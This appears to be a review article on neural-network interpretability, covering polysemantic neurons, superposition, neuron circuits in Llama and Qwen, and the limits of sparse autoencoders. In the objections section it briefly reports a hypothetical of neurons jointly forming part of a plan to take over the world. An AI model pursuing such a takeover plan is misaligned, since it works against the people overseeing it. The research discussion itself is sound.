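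Single neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. The conflicting top examples that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported came from BERT, where the strongest activations in one collection of text often fitted a simple description that failed on the next collection. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI, including Cammarata, tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations marked and asked it for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation, had it predict the neuron's activations on other text, and scored the explanation by how good the predictions were. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* recounts that the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

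A low score under this procedure has several possible causes. GPT-4 may have written a poor explanation of a sensible neuron, or failed to apply a good one. The neuron may also follow a single concept that people do not readily recognise. A comment on the same essay gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The inputs that activate it would look unrelated to a researcher who knows little thermodynamics.

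### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 with a toy model that has to squeeze a list of feature strengths through a narrow layer and then rebuild it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Here $x$ lists how strongly each feature is present, from 0 to 1. The matrix $W$ compresses the list, $W^\top$ expands it, $b$ is a list of constants, and training makes $x'$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature in the narrow layer.

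Take five features and a narrow layer with two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a network that tolerated no overlap would have to ignore three of the features. It can instead space all five directions evenly, like the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If each direction has length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength, then $W^\top W x$ is

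$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31),$$

because the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The ReLU deletes the negative entries. The two neighbours still get a false reading of 0.31, which a negative constant in $b$ can cancel. The constant also lowers the correct reading, but the network can make up for that with slightly longer directions. With directions of length 1.2 and constants of about $-0.45$, it rebuilds any single feature at full strength exactly.

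Trouble starts when two features occur together, and how bad it is depends on which two:

| Features present at full strength | Rebuilt list |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

In the last case the network misses both features that are present and reports one that is absent. If each feature occurs independently in half of the inputs, two or more will be present in 81% of inputs, which is too often for the scheme to work. If each occurs in one input out of a hundred, two or more will be present in only about one input in a thousand, and the occasional mistake adds less error than permanently ignoring three features. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in training. When features were common, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As they made features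 rarer, it first stored four, in two opposite pairs, and then all five in a pentagon.

The two numbers in this narrow layer are not strictly neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the layer, some of its neurons represented one feature and others represented several. So superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. In the rotated brightness network, each unit responds to both the left and right halves of the picture, even though there are only two features and each could have had its own unit.

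Superposition discouraged people who were trying to interpret single neurons because it groups features arbitrarily. Five features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 orders, and if the features are independent and equally important, all 12 work equally well. Knowing that two features share a neuron would then tell us nothing about their roles in the network. Many researchers concluded that they would first have to separate the features with a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set.

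### Circuits made of neurons

Part of the evidence for SAEs came from comparisons with neurons, and some of those comparisons used the wrong coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work on circuits used an MLP's output as the "neuron" baseline. That output comes after the second weight matrix, so its coordinates are those of the residual stream, whereas the neurons are the activations before that matrix.

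They compared the options in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is", with harder versions such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. The measure $m$ was how much the model preferred the correct form of the verb. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

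$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged out. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.6 with only the circuit left, faithfulness is 0.9. They then did the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, and put the result into the same formula. They call that score completeness, and it should be close to 0, since the rest of the model should not be able to do the task alone.

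Circuits built from true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, which removed most of the apparent advantage of SAEs. The remaining gap came from how researchers choose the units. A common method, integrated gradients, estimates each unit's importance from the slope of $m$ at several points between two inputs (ten in this study). These estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which computes one slope through a version of the model with its nonlinear steps frozen at their current values. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token where it mattered) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. Neurons also leave no error term, the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

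A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also studied the connections between neurons, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, and needed around 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Results on the agreement task show how many neurons matter, but not that any of them has a recognisable meaning.

Their second experiment deals more directly with meaning. They asked a chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 of these by hand, using descriptions that an automatic system had written earlier, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer.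 Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

This is good evidence that some neurons have the causal roles their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose these 23 for their particularly meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 out of the groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them.

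### The cat and car neuron, reread

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata moved the argument from circuits to the meaning of neurons themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread its classic examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce much of the original evidence by co-authoring *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's labelling project.

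Cammarata looked again at the pictures for the cat and car neuron to find a single thing it might be responding to, and settled on a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it. These cases matter more than the cats and cars because the "cats or cars" description was not based on them and is wrong about them. The neuron does still detect cats and cars, and HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make this clear, with the V shape as what they share.

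Cammarata reports more than a hundred other InceptionV1 neurons that each detect a pose or outline that dogs, cars and other objects can share. The pictures that activate each neuron most strongly look like a random mixture if you describe them with nouns. One of Cammarata's working rules is to try describing a neuron without naming any group of objects.

The essay's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things similar to what it already detects, and then things similar to those. One language neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated, but each is similar to "diy". Another neuron, in a large commercial model, responded to "pr", to stretches of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr", and the Bengali words also turned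 out to fit the pattern.

Superposition and recursive generalization make opposite predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so the grouping is arbitrary. Recursive generalization instead groups things that the network treats as similar, which makes the grouping a clue to how the network works. Cammarata accepts that superposition may exist somewhere, but thinks it is too rare to prevent researchers from studying neurons directly.

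The last layer of InceptionV1 is a harder case, since almost none of its neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the architecture, which made the later layers overflow. Nearly all (99–100%) of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after changes that other researchers had invented to help deep layers learn. The model was no larger and its training data was the same, which is a problem for the idea that a lack of room explains the mixtures.

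### What the percentages count

The essay's most quoted number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

Poles are a consequence of how recent models compute their MLPs. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive. In a gated MLP, which Llama and Qwen models use, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the MLP computes from the residual stream $h$:

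$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h).$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate because it is near zero unless $g \cdot h$ is positive. The second factor can have either sign. If $g \cdot h = 2$ and $u \cdot h = -3$, the gate is 1.76 and the activation is about $-5.3$, so the neuron adds about $-5.3w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its output vector. Large positive and large negative activations have opposite effects and often occur on very different inputs, so Cammarata labels them separately, as the neuron's two poles.

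Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that this 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, although some excited commentary compared the two. Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools produced a figure in between.

| Figure | Model | Units counted | What it took to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's short explanation predicts over half the variance |
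| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The first two figures differ because the labellers and the standard changed. Both figures concern the same model, so the neurons cannot have become clearer, and with a sample of 500, chance would move a figure of 70% by only about four points either way. In 2023 an explanation had to predict the neuron's activations, so a neuron with an obvious main meaning could fail because the explanation did not cover its many weak activations. Under the later standard, a neuron passes if it has one main meaning, and its other activations don't count against it.

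The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. If every neuron in a network detected one thing at its positive end and something unrelated at its negative end, every pole would have a single job even though no neuron did. This distinction hardly matters in GPT-2, whose nonlinear function never lets an activation fall much below zero, but it might matter a great deal in Qwen. The Qwen figures also depend on the audit's thresholds, such as how small an offshoot must be to be ignored. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata as finding similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, with details to follow in a companion paper. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that sceptics were waiting for that paper before drawing conclusions.

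### What a neuron writes

All three of those counts start from what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of what activates it does not mention "John".

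Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three standard objections to using single neurons as variables, and they test their answers by switching neurons off or moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The first objection is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The second is that layers don't share a common code, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. They find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that the network spreads each fact over many neurons. They agree that many neurons usually have to be changed to make the model get a fact wrong, but they find that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to that fact.

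The 1% figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, although both favour neurons. It counts occasions on which a neuron is active, whereas Cammarata counts poles, and it covers concepts that the neuron contributes at the same moment. The "John" neuron passes this test easily, even though someone who knew only that it was active could not tell whether the text was about a hacking tool or an evangelist. The neuron has two meanings if we describe what it reads, but one if we describe what it writes. The second description is clearly better for predicting the model's next word, but it would be nearly useless for finding out whether the model is representing the concept of hacking.

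### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, one of his complaints is that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. "Do it yourself" and "iy" show the problem, because almost any two things have some property in common, and a determined interpreter with a good language model can usually find a chain of similarities between them. Cammarata replies that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer's lack of a good explanation so far, and that the grouping shows what the network itself treats as similar.

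Both of them have a point, and the disagreement is partly about what a label is for. A loose label may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a neuron does, but it predicts nothing if the interpreter can broaden it to cover each new exception. The V-shape description is better than the "iy" chain because it predicts which new pictures should and should not activate the neuron.

Nanda also objects that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Researchers would never discover this by labelling each neuron separately. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, because each neuron that someone explains limits what its neighbours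 could be doing. On this view, explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts one cares about. Cammarata calls the stronger claim, that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

Other researchers were harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University as calling the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could identify nearly every part of a network and still not know why it works. Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

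Some evidence already suggests that combinations of neurons matter. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) broke MLP activations into small groups of neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered the models' behaviour better than SAE features did, and related concepts reused some of the same groups. Neurons may therefore be good building blocks even where a single concept takes several of them. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable, so the two findings can both be right.

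### Training networks for readable neurons

If architecture affects how readable neurons are, researchers can also design for it. Elhage and colleagues tried this in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), where they replaced the usual nonlinear function in a transformer's MLPs with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its share. It turns $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(1.42, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ into $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. The two original lists have the same length as vectors, but the signal spread over many neurons loses much more of its strength than the one on a single neuron. In models with SoLU, the proportion of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to 60%. SoLU alone made the models perform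 worse, and Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by rescaling the activations afterwards with a LayerNorm. But the rescaling also meant that the network could avoid the penalty by spreading a feature thinly over many neurons, because the LayerNorm would amplify it again. They found evidence that this was happening, so SoLU had probably made some features easier to see while hiding others.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many units. This sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate the stream, because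 a rotation would make zero weights nonzero.

The researchers tested the result on 20 simple tasks, removing as many units as they could while the model could still do each task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that should end a string in a program, and it is small enough to describe completely. First, one MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. An attention head in a later layer then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer. Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly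 predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a fixed number of parameters, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than Llama or Qwen has. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, so that a change to a readable neuron in the sparse model could carry over to the ordinary one, but these results were preliminary.

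## Can a learned set of directions do better?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to remove superposition from the network itself before they turned to SAEs. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This left no room for overlapping directions, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. The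 researchers then left the network as it was and looked for better variables in its activations.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Sharkey and colleagues break it into two claims: when several concepts are present, their vectors add up, and when a concept is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction. In symbols,

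$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and a weak version only some. Barez and colleagues count the successes of probes and steering as support for the weak version. The strong version is false for at least some models, including those that arrange concepts along curves.

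The equation alone hardly narrows the choice of variables, because any two non-parallel directions can describe every point in a plane, as the brightness example showed. The choice narrows if we also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few of the concepts a network can represent are present at any one time. For example, with the five directions arranged in a pentagon, the vector for the first feature at strength 1 is also the sum of its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions are accurate, but if concepts are rare, the first is much more likely to be right because it needs only one concept instead of two.

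### The sparse autoencoder

Finding the sparsest description of a vector is, in general, too hard to compute exactly. An SAE learns a fast approximation. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a learned direction of length 1. Researchers call one entry of the list, together with its direction, a latent, and the whole set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations,

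$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents.

The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The encoder assumes that one weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect a concept. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose this weak detector, because a more powerful one might recover concepts that the network's own layers, which work much like the encoder, could not access.

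The squared error weights a concept by how much of the activations' size it accounts for. Leaving out a concept that barely changes the activations therefore adds little error, even if that concept determines the network's answer. The SAE's training never uses the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use effects on the output as a separate check.

The penalty is based on the assumption that few concepts are present at once, but it increases with the strength of each concept as well as with their number. If a concept's true strength is $a$ and the SAE outputs $z$, then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.9. The directions must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without making the description sparser.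 A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, which avoids shrinking the ones it keeps.

### From 512 neurons to millions of latents

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one attention module and one MLP of 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model that nobody could fully explain. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, but concentrated on one with 4,096. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable, and that several were specific causal units that did not correspond to any neuron. They took no position on whether the model is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient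 description after the fact. However, they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that the features exist beyond individual models.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. The larger dictionaries contained latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, but it left out some of the information the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

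### Imitating a layer's computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it receives the vector that enters an MLP and learns to predict the vector that leaves it:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}).$$

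Here $z$ is again a sparse list of strengths. Each latent connects a direction the layer reads to a direction it writes, so the transcoder can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build a replacement model, in which transcoder latents replace every MLP. Barez and colleagues note that, for a model with 18 layers, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of a set of ordinary text prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added information from the original model's run on that prompt, including its attention patterns, the factors it used to rescale activations, and an error term at each layer. If an MLP's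 true output along some direction is 5 and the latents supply 4.2, the error term supplies the remaining 0.8.

With these additions, the replacement reproduces the original's activations exactly, and the influence of one latent on another becomes simple enough to trace from the prompt to the answer. The error terms would guarantee this exact match for any transcoder, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are good variables. To judge the latents, we need to know how much of the answer depends on them and how much depends on the errors. According to Sharkey and colleagues, earlier work on SAEs found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error, so the error probably contains structure that the dictionary has missed. The traced circuit also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

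### Splitting and absorption

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's own variables. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), such a list would have to be unique and complete, and its entries would have to be atomic, meaning that they do not divide into smaller ones.

The first problem to appear was feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can be helpful, as when a latent for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it leaves open whether the network has one variable for base64 or three, since the answer depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chose.

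Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to "short" is active instead. This happens because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction $s$ and "short" by a direction $t$ at right angles to it, and both are present at strength 1 when the word is "short". An SAE with one latent for each direction has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent instead points along $(s + t)/\sqrt 2$, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, at strength $\sqrt 2$, and the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. The change does no harm on other words, because "short" always starts with S and so the SAE never has to reconstruct $t$ without $s$.

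*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both problems in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To find splitting, the researchers trained probes to identify a word's first letter from a limited number of latents. For L, using two latents instead of one made the probe much better, which suggests that the SAE had divided "starts with L" between the two. For N, the second latent hardly helped. To find absorption, researchers can look for words where an ordinary probe detects the letter, the letter's own latent is inactive, and another active latent points partly in the probe's direction.

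Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This is a problem because larger and sparser dictionaries are also the obvious way to reduce reconstruction error without losing sparsity. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every data point, which would be perfectly sparse and explain nothing. Absorption also makes a latent's failures systematic when it is used as a detector. The strongest examples for a "starts with S" latent would all fit the label, so someone looking at them would not see that the latent misses the word "short".

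### Missing latents and compound latents

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. A latent that improves the smaller SAE's reconstructions carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstructions get worse, the smaller SAE was already representing that information, and the reconstructions now include it twice.

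The two cases correspond roughly to how similar the latent is to its nearest counterpart. Leask and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its similarity was below 0.7, and 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart has a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE was incomplete as well as coarser, since its errors rose by 0.59 when that latent was active, twice as much as the larger SAE's did.

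Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which splitting does not predict. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can have one latent for each combination and use only one at a time. As with "short", one fewer latent is active, although colour and shape are independent here and the compound latents add no information.

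To see how common compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", to reconstruct each of the first SAE's 49,152 latent directions from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

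The pieces accounted for 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. That is a lot for four pieces per latent, but the other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also examined the dictionary's geometry rather than the network's computation, so their experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining these parts. It does show that an SAE's latents need not be atomic. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

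### Different seeds, different latents

Dictionaries of different sizes might be expected to differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size fixed and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. They trained every SAE on the same activations in the same order. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs up the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

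Two SAEs for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents, and two for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short fragments inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no concept of these abbreviated country names.

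Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of having a close match in another SAE. Most latents reappeared nearly always, a smaller group almost never, and few were in between. The figures from the different experiments are not strictly comparable, because the networks, layers and matching rules differ:

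| Network | Latents per SAE | Type of SAE | Share that recurs with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, in earlier studies | Smaller dictionaries | ReLU | Over 90% |
| GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | TopK | About 75% |
| Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | TopK | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 | TopK | 30% |

Within a single network, Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement as they made the dictionary larger, and more as they trained for longer.

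The unstable latents in GPT-2 mattered less than their number suggests. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, but this still damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far less than removing the stable ones did. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

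Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable latents are more than noise. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did about as well on another SAE with a different seed, so the instability seems to belong to a particular region of the activation space. They suggest that each SAE describes this region with different axes, much as left and right brightness or contrast and total brightness can describe the same pictures. This happened in artificial data with known features, where the SAEs recovered the subspace that contained the features but not the features themselves. In GPT-2, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space. Any two subspaces of that size overlap considerably, so the classifier result is better evidence of a shared region than the overlap is.

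### Random networks and random directions

If latents reflect what a network has learned, SAEs should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
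- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which every word received a fresh random vector each time it appeared.

For 100 latents from each SAE, a Llama model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the latent. Explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and both scored much better than the control. Standard measures of SAE quality showed a similar pattern.

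The control suggests that consistent starting vectors are one reason. A network with random weights still gives the word "dog" the same starting vector every time, so some direction will respond to "dog", and that latent is easy to explain. The control removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also found that passing data through a random MLP can make it look sparser.

Their first version concluded that SAEs may offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The 2026 revision claims only that average explanation scores cannot show that an SAE has found learned computations, and it allows that SAEs on trained models may still find them. Their data support this narrower claim. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect of abstract concepts, while latents in the random models responded to one or a few particular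 words at every depth.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B with a fixed random encoder, a fixed random decoder, or a decoder whose directions could each turn at most 37 degrees from a random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. The restrictions left room for learning, since 37 degrees is a loose limit and the rest of each SAE still learned from real activations. Even so, scores that barely change under these restrictions can't be good evidence that the directions an ordinary SAE learns are the right ones.

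Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They made each 100-dimensional vector by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other leading types recovered almost none, even though they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the directions that produced them.

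### Better dictionaries, or more modest claims

Some defenders of SAEs treat these failures as problems of training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. But stability doesn't guarantee correctness. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agree less across seeds than older SAEs with a sparsity penalty, yet TopK SAEs were best at recovering the true directions in the artificial data.

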